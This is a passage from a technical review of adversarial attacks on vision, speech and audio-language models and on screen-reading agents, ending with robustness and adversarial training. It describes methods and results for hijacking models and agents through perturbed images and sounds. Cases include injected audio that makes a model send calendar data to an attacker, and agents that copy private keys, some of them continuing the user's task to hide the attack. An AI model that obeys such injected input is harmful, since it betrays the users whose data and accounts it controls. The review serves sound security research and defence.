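| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 62% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 71% | 81% |

The Claude models were easier to attack than the GPT models here too, so this difference does not depend on the change of judge. The results also suggest that OpenAI's models had become more resistant before GPT-6. In Yuan and colleagues' test, M-Attack-V2 reached only 71.6% on GPT-5.4 even at the looser threshold, well below its rates on GPT-5.

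Some of this resistance depends on which attack is used. On GPT-5.6 Sol, IAU-FOA succeeded almost twice as often as M-Attack-V2, although both used the same surrogates. Jia and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models, so the rates in the earlier table may understate how often the newest attack could succeed against them.

Outsiders cannot tell what caused these differences. A company may have switched to an encoder more or less similar to the open surrogates, changed how it resizes images, or trained its model on perturbed images. Any of these could change the success rate.

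### When images fail to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues reached a very different result in 2024. They optimised images to make open vision-language models give harmful answers instead of refusing, using an output objective summed over many prompt-response pairs. They attacked and evaluated more than 40 models.

The adversarial images always worked on the models they were computed on, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Computing one image on eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one model, and the image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

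Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer should be easier:

- Overlapping training data. Four models started from identical weights and trained on the same data, with additions for three of them. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself.
- Further training. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data lost most of its effect by the third pass. The score was then about 40%, close to the 30% measured without an attack.
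- A different training procedure. Some developers train the connector alone before they train it together with the language model. An image computed on a model without this extra stage did not transfer to an otherwise identical model that had it.
- Many close relatives. Images computed on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, unless the ninth had the extra training stage.

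The failure with the extra stage suggests that the connector affects transfer. Both models began with the same encoder, connector and language model, but the extra stage changed the connector before joint training. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

This helps to reconcile their findings with the success of M-Attack-V2. A perturbation computed with an output objective can exploit details of the surrogate's language model and connector as well as its encoder. One computed with an embedding objective depends only on the encoder. If a victim's encoder has learned similar features, its connector and language model will process the encoder's output as usual and describe something like the target.

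The two kinds of attack also have different criteria for success. M-Attack-V2 succeeds if the model describes roughly the scene the attacker chose, in any words. Schaeffer and colleagues needed the image to change the model's behavior across many prompts. Safety training does not explain why their attacks failed to transfer, because they transferred no better to models without it.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer another possible reason. Their images had 512 × 512 × 3 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million images. The text attacks that inspired their work, which did transfer between models, had only about 10 to the power of 100 possibilities. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that works on eight models for reasons specific to those models. Random crops and colour changes narrow the search by ruling out patterns that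 work only under one exact set of conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they stress that they do not claim transfer is impossible.

No study has compared the two objectives on the same models with the same crops and surrogates, so it is unclear how much each of these reasons matters. The Omni-Attack results described earlier suggest that the objective matters, because that attack matched embeddings and got GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers chosen in advance. An attacker can therefore get a specific answer from a closed model if a picture could plausibly lead to it.

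Attacks have transferred between closely related models, which matters for products that companies build by adapting an open model. An attacker can download the original model and other versions derived from it, and even an image optimised against these for a specific output may then work on the product. How well it works would depend on how much further the company has trained the model.

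## Perturbations of speech and other sound

An attacker can also perturb a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence nobody said or a voice assistant fails to respond to its user. As with images, a program uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the input to choose the perturbation. But recordings differ from images in how models process them, which changes people notice, and what happens to them between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

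### A signal that unfolds over time

At 16,000 samples per second, ten seconds of sound contain 160,000 numbers, slightly more than a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Each sample usually has one of 65,536 values, compared with 256 for each number in the image, so an attacker can change it in finer steps.

Controlling the output is harder. A classifier picks one label, but a recogniser has to turn a stream of sound into a sequence of words without knowing where each word begins. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To read off a phrase, the program merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. Many sequences of symbols, called alignments, therefore produce the same phrase p, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

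Pr(p) = Σ_π Π fᵢ(πᵢ)

Here, πᵢ is the symbol that alignment π assigns to frame i, and fᵢ(πᵢ) is that symbol's probability. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for the blank. The phrase "a" can come from "a" twice (0.36), "a" then a blank (0.24), or a blank then "a" (0.24), so its probability is 0.84. Developers train the recogniser to minimise −log Pr(p) for the correct phrase. An attacker can use the same loss with a phrase they choose.

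### Measuring loudness

Researchers usually describe the size of an audio perturbation by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_signal / P_perturbation)

P is the power, the average of the squared sample values. If speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation has an amplitude of 0.01, their powers are 0.01 and 0.0001. The ratio is 100, so the SNR is 20 dB. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, and halving the perturbation's amplitude adds about 6 dB.

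Like the norms used for images, the SNR only approximates what people notice. It averages over the whole recording, so it doesn't show whether the perturbation falls during a loud vowel or during a silent pause, where a listener would hear it much more easily.

### Making a recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker with white-box access could make DeepSpeech transcribe almost any recording as any sentence. They chose ten incorrect target sentences for each of 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, meaning that every character of the transcript matched the target sentence.

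They measured the perturbation by its peak instead of its power. On average, the peak was 31 dB below that of the original recording, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Some targets needed a much louder perturbation than others:

| Target | Peak relative to the original |
|---|---|
| No transcript at all | Below −45 dB |
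| A chosen sentence, starting from speech | −31 dB |
| A chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB |
| 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB |

Silencing speech is easiest because the attacker only has to suppress sounds, without creating new ones.

The one-step fast gradient sign method could cause misspellings in DeepSpeech's transcripts but not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the conversion of sound into frequencies and to DeepSpeech's recurrent layers, which pass information from frame to frame and make the output highly nonlinear. Local linearity therefore explains adversarial examples less well here than for image classifiers.

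A little random noise undid the quietest perturbations. Making them withstand such noise required about 10 dB more distortion, or three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more.

### Hiding a perturbation behind louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 encoders use models of this effect to save space, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of model to hide perturbations.

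Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the idea to Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, again with white-box access. Their program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency. From the loudest frequencies, it calculates a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound at frequency k. The attack then minimises

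L(F(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where t is the target sentence, p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and α sets how much audibility matters. If the threshold at some frequency is 50 dB, a perturbation of 45 dB adds nothing to the second term and one of 58 dB adds 8. The perturbation can therefore be strong wherever the speech covers it. The search first finds a small perturbation that works and only then moves it below the threshold, because doing both at once proved difficult.

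The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested. To find out what people noticed, Qin and colleagues compared the new perturbations with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method. They recruited 80 listeners with headphones and excluded three who failed control questions.

| Listeners' judgment | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
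| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Preferred the clean original as more natural | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |
| Called it identical to the clean original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Without the original for comparison, listeners could hardly tell speech with masked perturbations from clean speech. Most listeners noticed the older perturbations, which Carlini and Wagner had called nearly inaudible.

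### A short sound that silences Whisper

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each recording, which is impossible for live speech because the attacker doesn't yet know what the speaker will say. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, instead computed a universal perturbation, meaning one that works on many inputs. It is a 0.64-second burst of sound that the attacker adds before any speech.

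Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a token that marks the end of the text. With white-box access, Raina and colleagues searched for the 10,240 audio samples that made this token most likely to come first across a set of training recordings. They limited the samples' peak amplitude to 0.02, or 1/50 of the largest value a recording can hold.

A separate burst of sound was computed for each of eight versions of Whisper. Each burst produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings from the collection used to compute it, and for at least 92% of recordings from three other collections. A random burst had no effect. The recordings that still produced some text were mostly long, and their transcripts lost at least 40% of their words.

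In the direct tests, a burst computed on one version never silenced another. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because the end marker, unlike a word, has no real sound that every model must learn. A burst computed on three or four versions at once silenced at most two of them.

The burst leaves the speech itself unchanged but may be audible. The researchers expect it to sound like static, but they did not test it on listeners. Someone could use the burst to hide hate speech from automatic moderation or to keep a private conversation from being transcribed.

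### Language models that take speech directly

Older voice assistants turn speech into text and pass the text to a language model. Newer models process the sound directly, so a perturbed recording can change the answer or trigger an action without first producing a false transcript.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini. In its scenario, an attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, and a user then asks an assistant about it. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask.

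Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the program optimises each recording against 100 different user instructions. It also favours changes that make the model give more attention to the recording than to the instruction. On Voxtral-Mini, the attack succeeded more than 77% of the time with new instructions, compared with 18% to 65% for attacks optimised on a single pair of instructions.

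Some of the models are also harder to attack because they replace each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of audio tokens. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Chen and colleagues use the exact token when they run the model forwards and a smooth mixture of tokens when they calculate the gradient.

The attacks made models claim that a recording was empty, refuse a request, give a phishing link or use a tool. Average success with new instructions was between 79% and 96%, depending on the goal. The attacks succeeded least often against SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, with rates of 15% to 42%. In the hardest tool test, the model had to look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini did this in 59% of trials, and in the others it often asked the user for confirmation.

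The perturbations imitate the echo of a room. For speech, their SNR was 29.3 dB, compared with 9.9 dB for an ordinary L∞ attack. However, the researchers compared each altered recording with a version that already had a natural echo, so the figure leaves out the echo. They call the changes imperceptible but did not test them on listeners. Someone who knew the original recording might well notice the added echo.

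### Playing the sound in a room

All the results so far come from feeding sound files straight into a model. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

One reason is that a microphone receives the direct sound together with echoes from walls and furniture. The room's effect is described by its impulse response r, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The recorded sound is then

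(x ∗ r)(n) = Σⱼ r(j) · x(n − j)

so each recorded sample mixes many earlier ones. An echo that travels 4.3 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives about 0.125 milliseconds later. That is half a cycle of a 4,000 Hz tone, so the echo partly cancels the tone. At 8,000 Hz the same delay is a full cycle, and the echo strengthens the tone instead. A perturbation that depends on an exact balance between frequencies can therefore fail even though the words remain clear. Loudspeakers and microphones also weaken some frequencies, background noise covers others, and the recogniser may start its frames at a different moment than the attacker assumed.

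To counter this, the attacker can simulate many rooms during the search and minimise the average loss over them:

average over r of L(F((x + δ) ∗ r), t)

At each step, the program randomly chooses the size of a room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the amount of echo. As with random crops of an image, this prevents the perturbation from depending on one exact set of conditions.

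Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to search for perturbations and 100 others to test them. Their ordinary perturbations never worked in the test rooms. The ones optimised for echoes worked 63% of the time, or 50% when the program also applied masking. But listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked versions, compared with 6% of clean recordings, so optimising for echoes removed most of the concealment. The researchers acknowledge that these perturbations did not fully work in real rooms.

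*Imperio* (2019) reports successful attacks in real rooms against an older type of recogniser that combines a neural network with a statistical model of speech. The attacks worked at distances of several metres, even when the microphone received only reflected sound. Perturbations computed with simulated echoes were more robust than those computed with echoes measured in real rooms, so the attacker did not need to visit the room first.

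Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested a language model that takes speech. They computed four seconds of noise to make Qwen2-Audio output the phrase "Hey Qwen", played it on a laptop and recorded it with an iPhone. Instead of simulating echoes, they varied the sound in other ways during the search:

| Variations during the search | Success after playback |
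|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and random noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and removal of random frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Each rate comes from only ten sampled answers, and the test used one pair of devices. The noise could reach an amplitude of 0.1, five times the limit for the Whisper burst, and Sadasivan and colleagues report no listening test. The experiment therefore shows that playback can work but leaves open whether bystanders would notice the noise.

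Changing the recorded noise's sample rate by 20% still reduced success to 0%, as did compressing it with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes sound in fewer bits. An attacker may be able to prepare for compression too. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes perturbations that survive lossy compression because the attack computes them in a codec's representation of the sound.

### Transfer to closed models

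Researchers have disagreed about whether gradient-based audio attacks transfer at all. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a review, found that most attack papers had not tested transfer and that those that had mostly failed to achieve it. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) countered that such transfer is feasible. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) tested earlier attacks on commercial transcription services. Two of the attacks transferred 10% and 22% of the time on average. A third reached 55% on the Chinese service iFlytek but did poorly on Tencent's and Alibaba's services.

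Results still depend heavily on the models involved. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that perturbations transferred between two recognisers that label each frame, as DeepSpeech does, but not from them to Whisper, which generates text token by token. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), perturbations computed on a small version of Whisper also worked on a smaller and a larger version. The Whisper burst did not transfer this way, so the attacker's goal probably matters as well as the model.

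*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on closed models. The attack moves a recording's embeddings away from their original position on several open encoders at once. It is untargeted, so it garbles the transcript without producing a chosen sentence.

They measured the damage by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table shows this rate for 200 English recordings, and for the attack on 200 Chinese ones.

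| System | Clean, English | Random noise, English | Attack, English | Attack, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% | 19.2% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% | 60.1% |

The random noise was slightly louder than the perturbations, so loudness doesn't explain the errors. On Gemini 3 Flash, a closed language model that takes speech directly, the attack raised the error rate on Chinese recordings to 81.3%. It also lowered the score that another language model gave Gemini's answers to questions about sounds, from 7.8 to 5.9.

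These perturbations are much louder than those in the white-box attacks. Their SNR was about 17.6 dB, so their amplitude was roughly an eighth of the speech's. Zhang and colleagues describe the sound quality as acceptable to listeners, which is a weaker claim than saying the change is inaudible.

These attacks seem to transfer for the same reason as attacks on images. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of their surrogate models and found a direction that the models shared. Moving 30 recordings along this direction alone gave one surrogate an error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared direction removed. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) This test covered models used in the search, so it is only indirect evidence about closed models.

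Targeted attacks have transferred more successfully, but only between closely related models. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had already worked on open models and sent them to three commercial services. Two of these ran versions of the same open models, and the attacks on them succeeded in 52% to 98% of cases, depending on the goal. The third, Mistral's Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as the attacked model but a different language model. Success rates there ranged from 14% when the goal was a phishing link to 65% when it was refusing a request. The shared encoder probably helped, as it did for the image models described earlier. These results are weak evidence about services whose encoder the attacker has never seen.

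Producing a chosen sentence is also a stricter goal than producing the loose descriptions that count as success in most image tests. If each character in a 20-character sentence had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole sentence would be correct only 12% of the time. The embedding objective that works well for images avoids this problem. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) applies it to sound by altering recordings so that their embeddings move towards that of a spoken command, but tests this only on one open model, Qwen2-Audio.

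The evidence for sound is much less mature than for images. Several image attacks have made current GPT, Claude and Gemini models describe a scene the attacker chose. Sound perturbations transferred to closed language models that take speech have been shown to do little more than garble transcripts and worsen answers. None of these studies made a closed model produce a chosen sentence unless it was closely related to the model used to compute the perturbation. There are also fewer studies of sound, and they test older systems, with no results for the GPT-6 models.

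Audio research has the advantage that a program can compare a transcript with the words spoken, without a language model as a judge. But the word error rate ignores meaning. Transcribing "send fifty dollars to Ann" as "send fifteen dollars to Ann" gives a rate of 20%, the same as misspelling only her name.

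## What changes between a test file and a deployed system

In a deployed system, the model is one of several steps, and a perturbation causes harm only if its effect survives all of them. For example, an employee photographs a café receipt and sends it to an expenses agent. The service stores the picture, often in compressed form, then shrinks it and may crop it or cut it into tiles. The model reads the result and writes an answer. A filter may check the answer before another program pays the refund.

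Experiments cover different parts of this chain. In many white-box tests, the perturbed image goes straight into the model. The transfer tests on GPT, Claude and Gemini models also included whatever resizing and filtering the companies apply to incoming images, but not the steps that another company's product would add.

### From upload to action

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including part of a perturbation. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on agents that shop online. Compressing every product picture lowered the attack's average success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%.

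Shrinking a picture often averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some perturbation patterns and keeps others. Changing a block of four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 leaves their average the same, while changing all four by +8 raises it by 8. An attacker can prepare for this by including the resizing in the search for a perturbation. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues did this in *MIP against Agent* (2025) when they attacked agents that operate a computer.

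Resizing can also help an attacker. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures with hidden instructions that appeared only after a product shrank the picture. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. The researchers first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards, to find out which scaling algorithm each system used. One of the products, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the large, harmless picture while the model received the small one.

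Cropping and tiling change where the picture falls on the encoder's grid of patches. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that even crops that overlap heavily can have almost unrelated gradients, so a perturbation computed for one position may have little effect in another. But tiling can preserve a perturbation, because each tile keeps fine detail that shrinking the whole picture would remove.

Companies may also modify the model to make it faster, for example by dropping the image tokens that seem least important. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) reports that dropping tokens makes models more sensitive to perturbations, and that the effect grows as the model keeps fewer tokens. The main cause is the ranking that decides which tokens to keep. Tests on the original model may therefore underestimate the risk in a faster version.

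A filter helps only if the attack produces something the filter looks for. Han and colleagues tried three checks designed for other attacks on web agents, and none lowered the attack's success rate by more than 5.4 percentage points. One of the checks detects malicious text in web pages, but a perturbed product photograph contains no such text.

The program that acts on a model's answer can stop an attack or make it worse. NVIDIA's altered traffic light could make a model answer "eject" when asked whether to stop or go. A program that accepts only "stop" or "go" can reject this answer, but one that passes on any text may send other parts of the system a command that the system's designers never considered. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check how the whole system handles unexpected output.

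### An exact file or an object in front of a camera

An attacker who uploads a file chooses every pixel value before the system processes the image, while one who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only what is printed on the sticker. The pixel values the camera records also depend on distance, angle, light, shadows and camera noise, which change as the camera moves.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over random viewing conditions, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. The simulated rooms in the audio attacks rest on the same idea. The program looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

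average over t of [log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

t is a random viewing condition, such as a rotation in dim light, and t(x′) is the picture the model receives under that condition. The function d measures how different the altered and original images look under the same condition, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

Suppose there are three viewing angles and two equally visible perturbations. Perturbation A gives the target label a probability of 99% from the front but 1% from each side, while perturbation B gives it 60% from every angle. A search that considers only the front view selects A, but one that maximizes the average log probability over all three angles selects B, because the average is −0.51 for B and −3.07 for A.

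For solid objects, the program changes the surface colours and simulates photographs from random positions. Each simulated pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, which makes gradients easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors. To fool an image classifier, they printed a turtle meant to be labelled a rifle and a baseball meant to be labelled an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints.

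| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. The experiment therefore showed that a computed change can still work when the object is photographed, although it covered only two objects and one classifier, whose weights the researchers had. They also found that a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, which is harder to hide.

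Attacks on commercial cars have been much less successful. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks from earlier papers on four car models from popular brands. They used open surrogate models to compute stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars' recognition systems. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the earlier papers.

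One probable reason is that these systems remember a recognised sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed every time the system could recognise it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the system checks 20 times and the results are independent. A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of checks hides it for the whole approach 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An attack that produces a false sign in 10% of checks succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Success rates on single pictures can therefore greatly overstate how well hiding attacks work on a moving car and greatly understate how well false-sign attacks work.

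### Striped patterns and depth

Some physical patterns cause errors without anyone having to search for a small perturbation. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 announcement from the University of Florida, describes a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side.

A stereo camera system looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. The point's distance is fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000 and B is 12 centimetres, a shift of 12 pixels corresponds to a distance of 10 metres. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well, and would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

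Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

The attack is physical, but the change is not small in the sense used here, because anyone can see the pattern even if it covers only part of the scene. An ordinary fence can have the same effect without an attacker. The error occurs when the system measures depth, before any language model interprets the scene.

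How much of the scene the pattern must cover seems to depend on its design and on the system. According to the university, a small pattern in the right place can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a pattern inside a patch had little effect. In its example, the system estimated that a patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres away. The paper therefore proposes more structured patterns.

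### Agents that read screens and take actions

An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, asks a model what to do next, carries out the action and repeats. An attacker can get a picture into the screenshot by posting it on social media, listing a product or buying an advertisement. No camera distorts the picture, but the attacker usually doesn't know the user's request or what else will be on the screen.

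Aichberger and colleagues placed perturbed pictures in a desktop wallpaper and in a social media post. The perturbed area covered about a seventh of the screen. Pictures optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, but they worked less reliably with other requests and never with other screenshots. When the researchers optimised each picture over 12 user requests and 12 screenshots, it also worked with new requests and layouts. The success rate was 100% when the model always output its most likely token and 75% to 90% with random sampling.

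Many agents label each item on a page, and the model answers with an instruction such as "click C". In an online shop, the same product may be item A on one visit and item C on the next, so an attack that always produces "click C" can select the wrong product. Han and colleagues therefore rearranged the page while searching for a perturbation and updated the target label each time. They also optimised only the few words that the agent turns into an action, not the explanation around them. This second change raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

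The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 17.4%. These rates are all for a budget of 16 and cover only tasks where the agent chose a different product without the attack. In tests of one of the agents on shopping sites, the rate was 73.2% at a budget of 8 and 93.8% at 16. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) also steered the shopping choices of agents built on open models, using a budget of 8.

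For an attack on an agent to succeed, the model's false answer still has to become a working action. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked this step in 600 attacks, each using a picture on a web page to try to make an agent run a harmful command.

- The model wrote the attacker's command in 507 cases (84.5%).
- The agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 282 cases (47.0%).
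- The command had its intended effect on the computer in 122 cases (20.3%).

The results varied widely between models. Attacks had the intended effect 55.8% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B but never on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although the latter wrote the command every time. In a separate test, the picture made the model write the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. The perturbation budget was about 32, twice the largest in the viewer studies described earlier, so people might well notice the change.

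The harm in these experiments depended on what the agent could do without asking anyone.

| Study | What the agent could do | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Run any Python code | Filled the computer's memory or opened a chosen website |
| Liu and colleagues | Enter commands in a terminal | Copied private keys, changed settings or stopped services |
| Han and colleagues | Click and complete orders | Chose the attacker's product and completed the purchase |
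| Trail of Bits | Use connected tools without confirmation | Emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent already needed to open a terminal to carry out the user's harmless request. In some successful attacks, it ran the harmful command and then continued with the user's task, which would make the attack harder to notice. Trail of Bits used Google's Gemini command-line tool with a connection that automatically approved every tool call by default. A request for confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the theft.

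Trail of Bits used hidden text, while the other three studies in the table used perturbations computed with white-box access to open models. There is much weaker evidence that small perturbations can control agents built on closed models. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, a black-box attack that matched CLIP embeddings changed the agents' choices no more than clean images did.

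Visible text in an image works better against closed models than small perturbations do. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) places written instructions on an image and rewords them until the agent follows them. It reports that earlier black-box image attacks were far weaker against leading models, and demonstrates its own attack on an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Products built on downloadable models

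When a company builds a product on a downloadable model, an attacker can download the same weights and compute gradients on a private copy. The attacker doesn't need to query the product until the attack is ready. Even if the company keeps its instructions, filters and later training secret, the attacker starts with most of the model.

Many American companies now use such models. A congressional investigation into Chinese models found that both startups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record). Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. It also reports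 that DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says this use is widespread but hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin. This may also make it harder for an attacker to find out which model to download. The committee is mainly concerned about dependence on China, but downloadable models from any country give attackers the same access.

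Attacks vary in how well they work after a company changes its model. Of Han and colleagues' perturbations, 81% to 94% still worked on newer or adapted versions of the model they had used, but only 4.5% to 23.8% worked on models from other families. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one picture on three versions of Llama 3.2, and it worked on all three but not reliably on a fourth.

The length of the answer may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues needed about ten tokens to be right, whereas the picture computed on the Llama models worked only if all 33 tokens of a program were right. If each token had an independent 97% chance of being right, the short answer would be correct 74% of the time and the program 37%.

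A product is exposed to image attacks only if it passes pictures from outsiders to the model, so adoption figures alone don't show how many products are exposed. A customer support service that handles only text, for example, is not. The damage from an attack depends on what the product can do with the model's answer.

### Uses outside research

The attacks on agents, cars and commercial assistants described so far are demonstrations by researchers. Han and colleagues swapped product pictures inside their own browser, so the altered pictures never reached a real shop or customer. Liu and colleagues used their own web pages and isolated virtual machines. Trail of Bits attacked products that people use, which is closer to a real incident, but its researchers staged the theft themselves.

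Criminals have used altered images against real moderation systems. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to evade automatic detection. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote sexual apps, and the advertisers spread their images partly through ordinary users' compromised accounts.

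The researchers ran the images through four detectors, including services from Google and Baidu, and 35.6% passed all four. The study counted only images that had evaded at least one detector, and it could not include images that the platforms had already blocked, so this figure is not the success rate of everything the advertisers tried.

The advertisers added noise, blur or texture, or removed the colour. Anyone could see these changes, so they were not small perturbations. The advertisers only needed the pictures to remain attractive to customers, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers seldom need invisible changes. Yuan, Tang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found evidence of a real attack with nearly invisible perturbations. The later studies described here don't document one either.

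Artists use small perturbations to protect their work. Before publishing digital copies, they alter them with Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago. Glaze computes a change that should make an image generator trained on the pictures learn a different style, while the artwork looks almost the same to people. It is meant to interfere with training, unlike the attacks on assistants and agents, which aim to change how an already trained model responds to a picture.

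## What makes a model or a defence robust

A model is robust if small perturbations seldom make its answers wrong. To measure this, researchers have to fix a perturbation budget and decide what the attacker knows. For a model F and n inputs xᵢ with right answers yᵢ, the robust accuracy at budget ε is

R(ε) = (1/n) · Σ 1[F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ]

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted change to it leads to a wrong answer. Nobody can try every change, so researchers usually run a strong attack and count the inputs on which it fails. This can overestimate robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed, but it can never underestimate it.

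A defence can also make a model less accurate on clean images. In the extreme case, a model that describes every picture as a dog never changes its answer under attack, but it is useless. Results for a defence therefore need to include accuracy on clean images.

### Training on perturbed images

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

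min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over permitted δ of L(F_θ(x + δ), y)]

θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. For each batch of training images, a program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. With three PGD steps per batch, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

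An invented example shows why this can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats. Each picture has one strong feature, such as ear shape, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat but has the wrong sign in 10% of pictures. Each picture also has 1,000 faint features, which are always +0.01 for a dog and −0.01 for a cat.

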